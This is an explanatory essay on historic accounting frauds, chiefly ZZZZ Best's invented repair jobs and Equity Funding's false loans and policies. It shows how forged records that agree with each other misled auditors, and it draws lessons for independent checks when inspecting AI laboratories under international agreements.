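# Accounting frauds built on forged records that agree with each other, and what they suggest for checking AI laboratories

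## What auditors check and what agreement between records can show

In an audit, an accountant from outside a company examines its accounts. Much of the work is picking entries in the accounts, asking for the documents behind them and looking for disagreements. Some companies have kept large frauds going by forging those documents, so that one false record seemed to confirm another.

ZZZZ Best, a California carpet cleaner, reported fast-growing income from repairing damaged buildings, but the repair jobs were invented. George Greenspan, who had audited the company's 1986 accounts, told a US House subcommittee in early 1988 that "at least six different sources, including payment for the job" had satisfied him that the jobs existed. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce published the hearings as *Failure of ZZZZ Best Co* (1988), and the textbook chapter *ZZZZ Best Company, Inc*, in *Auditing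 Cases*, reproduces the exchange. The subcommittee's chairman, John Dingell, said nearly 85% of the company's business was fabricated, according to the Los Angeles Times article *ZZZZ Best Case Places SEC Procedures Under Scrutiny*.

Greenspan asked the subcommittee what better evidence anyone could want, which was a fair question. Answering it takes some knowledge of how accounts work.

### The traces a sale leaves

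Suppose a furniture maker sells ten chairs to a hotel for $1,000 and gives the hotel a month to pay. Under double-entry bookkeeping, the maker records every transaction in its ledger (the master book of accounts) as equal amounts in two different accounts. On delivery, it adds $1,000 to sales and $1,000 to receivables, the account for money that customers owe. When the hotel pays, the maker takes $1,000 off receivables and adds $1,000 to cash. The hotel records the same purchase in its own books, first as $1,000 of furniture and a $1,000 payable, meaning a debt to a supplier. It clears the debt when it pays.

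| Record | Who normally writes it | Could the maker fake it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's ledger | The maker | Yes |
| Invoice | The maker | Yes |
| Delivery note | The carrier, with the hotel's signature | Yes, if the auditor sees only the maker's copy |
| Bank statement | The maker's bank | The maker's copy, yes; the bank's own record, no |
| Hotel's ledger | The hotel | No, unless the maker controls the hotel |

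Documents like these, which describe the same activity and can be compared, make up a record set. A real sale produces a record set without anyone planning it. The hotel records the debt to know what it owes, and the bank records the deposit to keep track of its customers' money.

The double entry itself catches slips. A clerk who forgets half of an entry leaves a ledger that does not balance. It is no protection against lies, because an invented sale balances as neatly as a real one. Staff at Equity Funding, an American seller of insurance and investments, relied on this for years. According to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), they added false customer loans to one account and matching commission income to another, with almost no supporting paperwork. (The AICPA, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, is the professional body for accountants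 in the United States.)

A false sale gets harder to hide when payment falls due. An invented hotel sends no money, so the $1,000 stays in receivables and starts to look like a bad debt. To hide this, the maker can forge a bank statement that shows the payment, or pass its own cash to a cooperating company that sends it back as "payment". In the second case, the bank's genuine statement also shows the money arriving.

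So the name printed on a document is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone else may be able to decide what the document says. The controller of a record is the person or company that can decide its contents. An independent source is a record or witness that the company under examination cannot write, alter or instruct.

Suppose six people who have never dealt with each other each have a one in ten chance of wrongly reporting that a job took place. All six will be wrong about one time in a million. But if one person writes all six reports and lies about the job one time in ten, all six will be false one time in ten, and the last five add no evidence to the first. Most real sets of records fall between these two cases, and an auditor cannot tell where by counting the documents.

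### What an audit promises

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its *AS 1000* (2024) sets the auditor's goal as reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which is an error or lie large enough to matter to an investor. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, short of certainty.

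Cost explains part of the shortfall. A large company may record millions of transactions, so the auditor usually checks a sample. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives an example in which an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000 and finds that the 50 items together overstate the true figures by $3,000. Since the sample is one twentieth of the list, the auditor multiplies by 20 to estimate a total overstatement of $60,000. The auditor then compares that estimate with the largest misstatement that would be acceptable in the account.

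A bigger sample makes this kind of estimate more reliable but does much less against forgery. An auditor who fails to recognize a false invoice will accept it whether the sample holds 50 items or all 1,000, and the PCAOB treats this as a separate risk that would remain even if the auditor examined everything. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on evidence, says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. It does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do further work when something suggests that a document is not genuine. The PCAOB accepted in an earlier version of its standards that collusion can make false evidence persuasive even to an auditor who has done the job properly.

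If auditors cannot reliably spot a good forgery, the remaining defense is to get evidence from someone the company does not control.

### Asking someone outside

The usual way to do that is a confirmation: a reply to an auditor from an outside party, such as a bank or a customer, about a balance or a contract. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) lays down how American auditors should now obtain one. In outline, the auditor must:

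1. Choose the balance or contract to ask about.
2. Find an outside party who knows the answer, and determine that the request carries the right address.
3. Send the request directly to that party.
4. Receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to the company first, the auditor asks the outside party to send it again.
5. Judge whether the reply is reliable. A reply from an unexpected address, or one without a signature, is a warning sign.
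6. Investigate differences, chase missing replies, and look for other evidence where no usable reply arrives.

Each step removes an opportunity for the company to deceive the auditor. Otherwise, the company could pick genuine items for the auditor to check, supply a friend's address, or replace the letter while carrying it.

The wording of the request also affects how reliable the evidence is. An auditor can state the balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB considers the blank form potentially more reliable, though fewer people may answer it. Auditors can also ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Silence then counts as agreement, but this is weak evidence because the recipient may never have opened the letter. Under the standard, auditors cannot rely on such requests alone.

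These rules apply to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, so they did not apply to the frauds discussed here. But the AICPA committee had already described the practice as customary in 1975.

Auditors depend on confirmations most when they check cash and investments, because a company rarely keeps either on its own premises. A custodian is a bank or other institution that holds cash or securities for someone else. In a trustee account, also called an escrow account, a third party holds money for others until set conditions are met. The hotel might pay its $1,000 to a lawyer, who releases it to the furniture maker once the chairs arrive. This puts the trustee, as well as the bank, between the auditor and the cash, because the bank takes instructions from the trustee and the account may be in the trustee's name.

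A custodian's reply is weak evidence if the company controls the custodian. Equity Funding claimed to own $2 million of commercial paper (short-term company debt) issued by a Yugoslav firm, Apatex. The paper was supposedly in safekeeping at Bishops Bank, which Equity Funding owned, and the AICPA committee concluded that a confirmation from that bank would not have been adequate evidence. Inspecting the paper would not have proved ownership either, because the bank traded in Apatex debt and an auditor might have found $2 million of it there that belonged to someone else.

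### Existence and completeness

The question in the Apatex case was whether something recorded in the accounts existed. Auditors also have to check whether the accounts leave out something that exists, which requires different tests.

An existence test checks that something in the records exists. For the chairs, the auditor starts from the $1,000 entry in the maker's ledger and follows it to the hotel. A completeness test checks that the records leave out nothing real, so the auditor has to start from a list that was not drawn from the ledger, such as the carrier's log of deliveries, and look for each delivery in the ledger.

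The records an auditor starts from limit what the test can find. A sample of ledger entries, however large, will not include a sale that nobody entered. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors who are looking for omissions to sample from a source that would contain the omitted items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales or later cash payments for unrecorded purchases. Even then, the test will miss anything that the source also omits. If the maker delivers some chairs in its own van, for example, the carrier's log will not show those deliveries.

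Completeness is the harder of the two to establish. The AICPA committee thought that little short of writing to every possible creditor would assure auditors of finding hidden debts.

### Why the checking has to stop somewhere

A company that knows which tests an auditor will run can prepare for them, and the auditor can respond with further tests. The AICPA committee that had to decide whether the Equity Funding fraud called for new auditing standards asked where this would end.

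When a customer confirms in writing that it owes the company money, the auditor could go on to inspect the customer's own books for the matching payable, or ask the customer's auditor for a certificate. The auditor could also verify that the signer had authority to sign, but another officer would have to vouch for that, and the auditor could then verify that officer's authority and signature too. The committee wrote that "there is no ultimate stopping place". Each further step takes time and money and adds some confidence, but none brings certainty. Auditors must therefore judge when to stop, and unless they have reason to be suspicious, they will at some point accept the document in front of them.

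The committee considered whether very large frauds should be an exception. It granted that a larger fraud is easier to catch, because it touches more accounts and more people know about it. But skillful collusion can cancel that advantage, and the committee did not think an ordinary audit could be guaranteed to find a fraud, however large. It recommended leaving the standards unchanged, apart from some points about confirming insurance policies and about dealings between related companies.

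The committee was judging its own profession's standards, and it did not examine what Equity Funding's auditors had actually done. Its argument that checking has to stop somewhere still seems right, but its own examples suggest that the choice of where to stop matters. Two of Equity Funding's supposed debtors were shell companies that it secretly controlled, and the committee conceded that customary checks might have failed against them. An auditor who checks a second signature at such a debtor only gets another record controlled by Equity Funding. The committee also suggested testing a lawyer's statement that the company faces no serious lawsuits by reading court records, which neither the company nor its lawyer writes. One check of that sort could be more useful than a long series of checks on records the company controls.

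### The question for AI, and the five companies

Inspectors of AI developers would face a similar choice about where to look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments might check a limit on large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Data centers would keep a registry of what their chips did, and inspectors would test whether it was correct. An agreement restricting AI research would raise the same problem, because inspectors would compare a laboratory's declaration (its formal statement of what computers it has and what it ran on them) with other records that the laboratory had mostly written itself. The comparison with accounting is imperfect, since the five frauds below relied heavily on claiming things that did not exist, while a laboratory breaking such an agreement would mainly want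 to hide what it had or did.

- Equity Funding Corporation of America, in the United States, sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package and filed for bankruptcy in April 1973.
- ZZZZ Best, also in the United States, cleaned carpets, claimed to restore damaged buildings, and collapsed in 1987.
- Parmalat, an Italian dairy and food group, became insolvent in December 2003.
- Satyam Computer Services, an Indian company that ran software and computer systems for businesses abroad, fell into crisis in January 2009 when its fraud became public.
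- Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments for merchants, filed for insolvency in June 2020.

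## Who controls each record: ZZZZ Best's invented repair jobs

An auditor whose documents agree with each other can start by listing them and noting who could decide the contents of each. For ZZZZ Best's repair jobs, nearly every entry would have led to the company's founder, Barry Minkow, or to someone he paid. This was hard to see at the time because the documents carried other companies' names.

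### From carpet cleaning to invented repairs

Minkow started ZZZZ Best, a carpet-cleaning business, as a teenager in his parents' garage in Reseda, Los Angeles. The business barely made a profit, and banks would not lend to him because of that and his age. According to *Auditing Cases*, he raised money by forging credit card charges, staging thefts to collect insurance, and kiting checks (moving checks between bank accounts so that the same money briefly appears in both).

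Minkow met Tom Padgett, who assessed claims for insurance companies, at a gym. He offered Padgett $100 a week to tell banks and other callers that ZZZZ Best sometimes won contracts to repair buildings after fires and storms. Padgett believed at first that this was a way around the insurance industry's red tape, but he later became a willing partner. He made several hundred thousand dollars from ZZZZ Best, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Appraiser Sentenced to 8 Years*. A prosecutor argued that Minkow could never have got started without Padgett's "willingness to lie".

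The invented repair jobs soon accounted for more of ZZZZ Best's reported revenue than carpet cleaning did. The company reported revenue of $4.8 million for the year to April 1986, nearly half of it fictitious, and $5.4 million for the next three months. *The Gatekeepers Are Still Accountable Even After Central Bank*, by Labaton, a lawyer for the investors who later sued, gives these totals. In the nine months to January 1987 the company reported $33.3 million, 89% of it from repairs. At his trial Minkow formally admitted that the repair business was "virtually entirely fictitious" and that 26 job sites were invented, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Witness Says Minkow Stashed Money, Spent Freely as End Drew Near*.

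### The shell companies and the circle of money

ZZZZ Best had shell companies (companies with no real business) that posed as the customers and suppliers for its repair jobs, much as Equity Funding had debtors it secretly controlled. Interstate Appraisal Services, which Padgett ran, supposedly hired ZZZZ Best on behalf of insurance companies. Assured Property Management supposedly looked after the buildings, and Marbil Marketing supposedly sold ZZZZ Best what it needed for the work.

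Minkow's accomplices controlled all three. In the investors' lawsuit, Marbil and Mark Morze, ZZZZ Best's financial officer, had the same lawyer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *In re ZZZZ Best Securities Litigation* (1994). The Los Angeles Times reported in *Minkow Disappeared After Firm Collapsed, Ex-Employee Testifies* that Morze later admitted helping Minkow falsify documents to make the jobs look real.

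With accomplices at both the customer and the supplier, ZZZZ Best could send money in a circle. Suppose it claimed a $1 million job with costs of $650,000, which fits the profit margin of 30% to 40% that it reported on repairs. The money could then move like this:

1. ZZZZ Best pays Marbil $650,000 for supposed materials.
2. Marbil passes the $650,000 to Interstate.
3. Interstate sends it to ZZZZ Best as payment for the job.

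ZZZZ Best's genuine bank statement would show both payments, as it would for a real job.

But the circle would come up $350,000 short, because the job had made no profit. Minkow could make up the difference with money from banks and investors, or leave it in the accounts as money Interstate still owed. Either way, the more profit ZZZZ Best reported, the more outside money it would eventually need. In December 1986 it raised $13.2 million by selling securities to the public.

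The company paid its supposed suppliers with cashier's checks, which a bank draws on its own funds. Minkow told people that paying this way got him cheap carpet. At the time, an ordinary check usually came back to the person who wrote it, with the depositor's name on the back. A cashier's check went back to the bank instead, so ZZZZ Best's files would not show where the money had gone.

### Greenspan's sources

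Greenspan, who worked alone in New Jersey, had audited the accounts for the year to April 1986. When he mentioned his six sources to the House subcommittee, he named only one, payment for the jobs. Some of the others can be identified from the rest of his testimony and what is known of his audit.

| What Greenspan relied on | Where it seemed to come from | Who could decide its contents |
|---|---|---|
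| Contracts and other job documents | Interstate and ZZZZ Best | Minkow and Padgett |
| Confirmation that the contracts existed | Interstate | Padgett, whom Minkow paid |
| Payment for the jobs | Interstate | Minkow and Padgett |
| Papers for payments to a supplier | Marbil | Minkow's accomplices |
| Comparison of ZZZZ Best's financial ratios with its industry's | ZZZZ Best's ledger and industry figures | Minkow for the ledger; nobody at ZZZZ Best for the industry figures |

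The industry figures were the only evidence Minkow did not control, and they could not show whether a particular building had flooded. Greenspan had not visited any of the sites. "It's not required," he told the subcommittee. "Sometimes you do; sometimes you don't." The AICPA later found no prima facie evidence that he had broken its code of conduct, and two state accountancy boards reached similar conclusions. If they were right, an accountant could meet the profession's standards while relying almost entirely on one group of conspirators for evidence.

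A record from a real company could also be false. Edward Krivda worked for a business that did sell carpet to ZZZZ Best. An audit report that exaggerated those sales named him as the supplier's sales manager, and he later admitted he had lied when he denied calling himself that. He pleaded guilty to making false statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 in Case Plead Guilty on Eve of Minkow Trial*. An auditor therefore has to ask who at the outside company is answering, as well as who owns the company.

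### What six agreeing records are worth

Even a small chance that one person controls every record takes away most of their combined weight as evidence. Suppose a real job always produces records that agree, and an independent record would wrongly support an invented job one time in five. Six independent records would then all support an invented job only (1/5)⁶ of the time, or once in 15,625. If all six supported the job, an auditor who had thought it equally likely to be real or invented could now put the odds at 15,625 to 1 that it was real.

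Now suppose that, for 1% of invented jobs, one person controls all six records and makes them agree. In the other 99% the records are independent, as before. The chance that an invented job produces six agreeing records is then:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (1/5)⁶ ≈ 0.01006

A real job produces them every time, so the odds that the job is real are 1 to 0.01006, or about 99 to 1. A 1% chance of common control has removed more than 99% of the apparent strength of the evidence. Collecting more records of the same kind hardly helps:

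| Agreeing records | Odds if all are independent | Odds with a 1% chance of common control | Odds with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 56 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 15,625 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 12 | 244 million to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If an invented job has a 1% chance of having all its records under common control, the odds that the job is real can never pass 100 to 1, however many records the auditor collects. The 1% figure is probably much too low, because anyone who invents a job has a strong reason to control the records that describe it. If half of all invented jobs came with six controlled records, six agreeing records would give odds of only 2 to 1.

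A seventh record helps much more if the person who might control the other six could not control it. In the case with a 1% chance of common control, adding a record that the same person might also control raises the odds only from 99.4 to 99.9. An insurer's own claim file, which the auditor gets directly from the insurer, would be outside that person's control. Even if such a record would also be wrong one time in five, adding it multiplies the odds by five, to about 497 to 1.

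This assumes that the records of a real job always agree. In practice clerks make mistakes, so one disagreement does not prove fraud, and agreement is slightly weaker evidence that a job is real than the table suggests. Common control of the records would still limit how much their agreement can show.

### The tour of the Sacramento building

Soon after Greenspan's audit, Minkow replaced him with Ernst & Whinney, then one of the world's eight largest accounting firms, because ZZZZ Best's investment bank wanted a better-known name for the coming share sale. Ernst & Whinney first reviewed the three months to July 1986. A review consists mainly of asking managers questions and looking for odd patterns in the figures. The firm was then to do a full audit for the year to April 1987, but never finished it.

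According to Labaton, the firm had several reasons to doubt the jobs before the share sale. The multimillion-dollar repair contracts were single sheets, on the same printed form that ZZZZ Best used for $100 carpet cleaning. They had no addresses, and Minkow said that the addresses and the insurance companies' names were secret. Every contract was with Interstate, and the auditors' files held a Dun & Bradstreet report with a credit rating of $50 for Interstate.

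Labaton was arguing for clients who had sued the firm, and these signs look clearer in hindsight. But the credit report is hard to dismiss, because Minkow had not written it and it described a company that was supposed to be paying ZZZZ Best millions of dollars.

To its credit, Ernst & Whinney did not settle for paper. It kept asking to see the repair sites until Minkow gave in. Before the first tour, Larry Gray, the partner in charge, signed a letter that Minkow required. The main conditions were:

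- He would not tell anyone else where the building was, including colleagues at his own firm.
- He would make no follow-up calls to contractors, insurance companies, the building's owner or others involved in the project.
- He would be the firm's only representative on the tour.

These terms cut Gray off from most of the people who could have told him the job was invented. The letter also described Assured, which was to run the tour, as unaffiliated with Interstate. But Minkow had set up both, so the auditors were accepting his word that two of his own companies were independent of each other.

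Two of Minkow's associates went to Sacramento to find a large building with construction under way. They posed as leasing agents and got the keys for a weekend by telling the site supervisor that a big tenant wanted to look around. Then they put up signs naming ZZZZ Best as the contractor. Mark Roddy, who played the building's manager, bribed a guard to greet him and another ZZZZ Best man by name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Behind Sting Operations for ZZZZ Best Given 5-Year Sentence*.

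Gray and a lawyer took the tour on Sunday, November 23, 1986. There had been no flood, and builders were finishing the building. But in a memo for his firm's files, which *Auditing Cases* reprints from the House hearing, Gray wrote that a water tank on the roof had emptied and flooded the building from the 18th floor down to about the fifth. He concluded that the tour had been useful, and listed the carpeting, painting and cleaning his guides had pointed out.

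According to the memo, Gray had gone to Sacramento alone in October and identified the likely site by its construction work. By chance, Minkow's men chose the same building. Gray and the conspirators had both been looking for a large building with work going on, and a city has a limited number of those, so the match was not the independent support it may have seemed.

The memo also mentions that a law firm occupied the 17th floor, one of the two floors directly under the tank. Its staff would have known whether water had come through the ceiling, but nobody was there to ask on a Sunday.

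Gray's visit was meant to check whether his client's internal paperwork was true. A congressman later asked him whether he had looked at the building permit or asked the owner about an insurance claim. Gray answered that neither was necessary, because he had seen that internal paperwork.

### A carpet larger than the building

In February 1987 the partner in charge signed another confidentiality agreement and visited a second supposed site, an office building in San Diego. Labaton reprints the single-sheet contract, under which ZZZZ Best was to replace 610,000 square feet of carpet and clean another 172,000 for about $8.26 million.

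The partner wrote in his memo that the building had eight stories, and he later testified that each floor covered about 15,000 square feet. The building therefore had about 120,000 square feet of floor, and the contract called for six and a half times that much carpet. The largest office building in San Diego at the time had only 525,000 square feet.

Minkow could choose which building to show and what his guides said, but he could not change the building's size. That made the building an independent source, and the auditor needed only to multiply two numbers and compare the result with the contract. Anyone who inspects a site can write down before the visit what the records imply about its size, contents or staff, and then measure or count those things while there.

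### The auditors' defense

Ernst & Whinney's partners testified on February 1, 1988, the second day of the hearings. They called the firm one of many victims of a well-organized fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best’s Accountants Cited for Laxity*. Leroy Gardner, the firm's accounting director for the western region, said it had done everything required and more. Gray said that "what I saw then made sense at that time".

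Dingell and Ron Wyden, another subcommittee member, replied that the site visits should have alerted the firm. They also criticized it for waiting six weeks after its resignation to tell the SEC what it had heard. Wyden accused the firm of acting more like ZZZZ Best's advocate than a watchdog for investors. He showed a video of a company dinner at which Minkow gave Gray a trophy.

The firm had a point about the effort behind the deception. The staged visits cost Minkow millions of dollars, and few auditors expect a client to bribe a security guard. The Los Angeles Times' *Minkow’s Alleged ‘Sting’ With Crime Lords Told* reported that Robert Bonner, the U.S. attorney in Los Angeles, criticized the firm for its delay but also doubted that any regulations could fully overcome such elaborate deceit. The elaborate deceit is a weaker defense for the letter, whose restrictions Gray could read before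 he signed it, and for San Diego, where the carpet would not have fit however convincing the deception was.

### How the fraud ended

Prosecutors dated the fraud from March 1985, so it lasted a little over two years. It came apart in this order:

- April 1987: An informant told Ernst & Whinney that one of its clients was a massive fraud and asked for $25,000 for the proof. The firm refused to pay but worked out that he meant ZZZZ Best. He then withdrew the allegation, and Minkow denied knowing him. Prosecutors later charged an accountant, Norman Rothberg, with taking a $25,000 bribe to recant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minkow Is Convicted on All Charges*.
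- May: The Los Angeles Times revealed that ZZZZ Best had put false charges on customers' credit cards in 1984 and 1985. Banks and other lenders began to look at the company more closely.
- May 29: Ernst & Whinney's auditors found canceled checks that Minkow had written to the informant he claimed not to know.
- June 2: The firm resigned, without telling the public why.
- July 3: ZZZZ Best announced that an inquiry by its independent directors and lawyers had raised "significant additional questions" about its repair figures. It also confirmed that Minkow had resigned, citing medical problems.
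- July: The company filed for bankruptcy. On July 16 Ernst & Whinney told the SEC about its suspicions, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The auditors received a tip first, but it stayed private, so investors and lenders could react only to the newspaper report in May. That report began with small customers. One of them, Robin Swanson, had lost $601 to ZZZZ Best and helped uncover the fraud, according to The Hustle's *The secretary who helped uncover one of America’s strangest Ponzi schemes*. The newspaper put the false charges at $72,000 in July 1987 and at $772,000 after Minkow's trial. Both amounts were tiny compared with the invented repairs, but the people charged were real customers outside the company who could check their own card statements.

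The auditors' silence let ZZZZ Best keep raising money, including $1 million from one of Minkow's close friends, who never got it back. The company had 15 days to report the change of auditor and Ernst & Whinney had another 30 to comment on that report, and both used all the time they had.

In May ZZZZ Best had also announced its largest contract yet, a $13.8 million job on two buildings in Dallas that Interstate and Assured had supposedly awarded. A reporter asked about it to Kurt Blackmon, who ran a large restoration company in nearby Fort Worth. Blackmon said he had never heard of a contract that big in Dallas, and that it would be the largest anyone had ever awarded. His own company had cleaned up the Las Vegas Hilton after a fire for $2.1 million. The Los Angeles Times published his doubts in July, in *ZZZZ Best Internal Probe Turns Up ‘Questions’ on Financial Statements*, too late to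 bring the company down. But Blackmon didn't need access to ZZZZ Best's books to doubt the contract, and an auditor could have telephoned him in May.

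## Choosing the sample and tracing it outside the company: Equity Funding's false policies

Before touring the Sacramento building, Ernst & Whinney's partner agreed not to contact the outsiders who could have exposed that fraud. Equity Funding's auditors made no such promise, and for the 1972 accounts they picked 2,000 customer loans to confirm directly with the borrowers. The letters failed to expose Equity Funding's fraud because the company had made the list the auditors picked from and could put its friends' addresses on the letters.

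### Loans that nobody had to repay for ten years

Equity Funding's main product combined life insurance with mutual fund shares. In an example from the AICPA committee, a customer buys $1,000 of fund shares, pledges them as security for a $400 loan, and uses the loan to pay the first year's premium. Each year the customer buys more shares and borrows again to cover the next premium and the interest. After ten years the customer sells enough shares to repay the debt. If the shares have gained enough to cover the premiums and interest, the insurance has in effect been free.

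The company earned commissions on the shares and the insurance, and interest on the loans. It first sold its own stock to the public in 1964, and by 1969 some investors were paying more than $80 a share, according to Robertson's 1973 Fortune article, *Those daring young con men of equity funding*. The high share price helped it buy other companies.

From about 1964, part of the profit supporting that price came from the false customer loans and matching commission income. One such entry a month, or even one a quarter, was enough until at least 1969, according to *How to audit a known fraud* (Grosman, 1976). Grosman was the partner at the accounting firm Touche Ross who led the audit after the collapse.

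Equity Funding's customers could leave their loans unpaid for ten years while their debts were supposed to grow, so a loan to a nonexistent customer looked much like a real one, with no missed payments to expose it. At the end of 1972 the ledger showed about $100 million of customer loans, of which $61 million was false.

But the false loans brought in no cash, and the company had real salaries, rent and interest to pay. The trustee who ran Equity Funding after its bankruptcy concluded that it had probably never made a profit (*Matter of Equity Funding Corp. of America*, US District Court for the Central District of California, 1975). The company kept going by borrowing and selling securities, and later found another source of money.

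### Policies sold to other insurers

In 1967 Equity Funding bought a small life insurance company, which it later renamed Equity Funding Life. Life insurers often pass policies on to a second insurer, called a reinsurer. The reinsurer takes over the duty to pay when customers die and receives most of the later premiums. Reinsurers will pay cash for a policy because it can bring in premiums for many years.

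Equity Funding Life had unusually good terms with its reinsurer. It kept the first year's premium and received cash from the reinsurer equal to about 80% of that premium. From the second year, it had to send the reinsurer 90% of the renewal premiums. It also promised to make up the difference if customers representing less than 85% of the premiums renewed for a second year.

Equity Funding's staff then began inventing policies and selling those too. The AICPA committee dated the first false policies to 1969, but Robertson thought the policies reinsured that year were probably all real and that staff began inventing policies in 1970, when genuine business was poor.

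An invented policy with a $1,000 premium brought in $800 from the reinsurer at once. A year later the reinsurer expected $900, and there was no customer to pay it. Staff could raise the $900 by inventing more policies, with premiums of $1,125, because 80% of $1,125 is $900. But the year after that, the reinsurer expected premiums on both batches. If the company started with $1 million of false premiums and paid the reinsurers only by inventing more, the scheme would grow like this:

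| Year | Owed to reinsurers on earlier false policies | Premiums on new false policies needed to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | $1.0 million (the starting batch) |
| 2 | $0.9 million | $1.1 million |
| 3 | $1.9 million | $2.4 million |
| 4 | $4.1 million | $5.1 million |
| 5 | $8.6 million | $10.8 million |

After five years the company would have invented policies with more than $20 million in yearly premiums, but would have gained only the $800,000 from the first year.

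This is too steep, because some real customers stop paying or die, and the company could report that some false ones had done the same. In a more careful estimate for Fortune, an accountant calculated that $1 million of premiums in the first year would require $250 million of false insurance by the fifth. (The $250 million is what the policies would promise to pay out on death, many times the yearly premium.) In the tenth year alone, the company would have to invent more than $3.7 billion of insurance.

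A growing share of the insurance that Equity Funding Life claimed was false. The false share was $1.3 billion of $2.2 billion at the end of 1971 and $2.1 billion of $3.2 billion a year later, so four fifths of the year's growth was invented. An executive who resigned in January 1972 remembered Fred Levin, the second most senior man at Equity Funding, saying, "But now we're trapped," which suggests he saw the problem.

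### The list of 50,000 loans

To test the customer loans, an auditor needs a list of individual loans that adds up to the total in the ledger. For the 1972 accounts, the auditors, Seidman & Seidman, let Equity Funding produce that list. The company had only about 20,000 real "programs", its name for packages of shares and insurance. Staff had the computer list the real loans repeatedly until the total was high enough, so the list appeared to show about 50,000.

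Staff left the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number off the list. Three digits allow only 1,000 endings, so each ending would appear about 50 times even on an accurate list of 50,000 loans, and repeated numbers looked normal. Every line matched a genuine file with a signed promissory note. If the auditors picked two copies of one loan, staff showed them the file of another loan with the same balance and last three digits, or forged one.

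The auditors then chose 2,000 programs to confirm with the customers. Robertson reported that one of the conspirators obtained the auditors' selection and entered it into the computer, which retrieved the missing names and addresses and showed which entries were duplicates. For the duplicates, staff substituted the addresses of colleagues and friends, who sent back the right answers. According to one story, some of the names came from the invitation list for an executive's wedding.

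The trick needed few false replies. If the auditors picked only one copy of a loan, their letter could go to the real borrower, who would truthfully confirm it. Staff had to intervene only when the sample contained two copies of the same loan. In a random sample of 2,000 lines from such a list, that would happen roughly 65 to 85 times, depending on how evenly staff had spread the copies. So although 60% of the list was false, friends would have needed to answer less than 5% of the letters.

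With the full loan numbers, the auditors would hardly have needed the letters. They could have sorted their 2,000 items by number and seen dozens of repeats, where a genuine list would have none.

The auditors had let the company make the list and then address the letters. The AICPA committee said that auditors should control how such a list is made and include names and full account numbers. If the auditors had also taken a complete copy of the loan file, including addresses, before choosing their sample, the company could not have known which addresses to change.

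### Letters to the salesmen and files made to order

No auditor asked policyholders whether they had policies with Equity Funding Life until rumors of fraud were circulating. Levin forbade this on the grounds that it would "upset the salesmen". Normal practice did not require it either, because a life insurance policy is mainly a promise to pay, and companies rarely have a reason to exaggerate what they owe. Equity Funding Life had a reason because it could sell each false policy to reinsurers for cash.

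Peat, Marwick, Mitchell came closest to finding the false policies. The firm worked for the parent company of Ranger National Life, one of Equity Funding's reinsurers. The parent company's president wanted to be sure that the policyholders weren't "fenceposts", so the company sent the accountants to look at the policies Ranger was buying. On their second visit, early in 1971, they found problems such as missing files in more than 20% of their sample.

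Because Levin would not let them write to policyholders, the accountants wrote to the salesmen who had supposedly sold the doubtful policies. They sent 66 letters to Equity Funding's branch offices, and 49 came back confirming the policies. One participant in the fraud had the impression that someone had told the branches the letters were a mistake and that they should confirm and return them. A few branches missed the message and sent back denials. Officials then planned to pose as salesmen around the country and confirm the policies over a speakerphone while the accountant listened, though Robertson could not establish whether they did.

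The accountants had let Levin decide whom they could ask, and he left them with people who worked for Equity Funding. Even so, 17 of the 66 letters produced no confirmation, from policies that already looked doubtful. That should have been enough to stop Ranger buying. When the accountants came back for a third visit, officials said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left for good. By the end of 1972 Ranger held $835 million of insurance from Equity Funding Life. An inspector who is refused in this way can at least record a failed check, so that the refusal appears in the results.

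Most of the false policies existed only as computer records. When an auditor asked for the papers behind one, staff either forged the application, medical report and policy, or supplied the papers of a real policy that had ended. The company also had a small office a couple of miles from its headquarters where young employees made up paper files, apparently without understanding what they were for. The office was eventually supposed to make a file for every false policy, but it was far from finished when the fraud collapsed.

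Equity Funding's auditors gave the company time to produce the files they requested. A forger with a day to produce 20 files may manage it, but an auditor who chooses 20 names and goes straight to the filing cabinet will find some files missing. Their absence is useful evidence even if the company produces them the next morning.

### Two sets of books that did not match

Newspapers called this a computer fraud, and accountants repeated a version of the story for years. Flory and Cooper (1976), in *Equity Funding*, described false policies scattered through the company's magnetic tapes and linked by secret codes, with special programs that kept them out of the printouts auditors saw. At least the codes were real, since staff marked the false policies with department numbers and billing codes, including "Department 99". Some data-processing workers wondered why Department 99's customers never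 got bills.

The AICPA committee preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud". Staff wrote most of the false ledger entries by hand. The computer saved them a great deal of clerical work, for instance by spreading a year's false policies across all 12 months so that they did not appear in one suspicious lump. People could have done that by hand too, and the committee thought ordinary audit methods should have uncovered the fraud without any special knowledge of computers.

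The false records were also far less consistent than the popular story suggests. For a real program, the marketing company recorded a loan to the customer and a premium it owed to Equity Funding Life, which recorded the policy and the premium due. The AICPA committee, which had the trustee's later reports, found that the false loans and false policies were separate schemes, although Robertson, writing four months after the collapse, had described them as connected in this way. The false entries in the two subsidiaries did not match in type or amount, and staff apparently made supporting documents only when auditors asked for them.

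The records agreed with each other only where someone had already looked. An auditor who traced a handful of false policies from Equity Funding Life's files to the marketing company's loan records would probably have found no matching loans. When Touche Ross arrived in April 1973, the marketing company's ledger showed about $108 million of loans, but its detailed computer file added up to $43 million.

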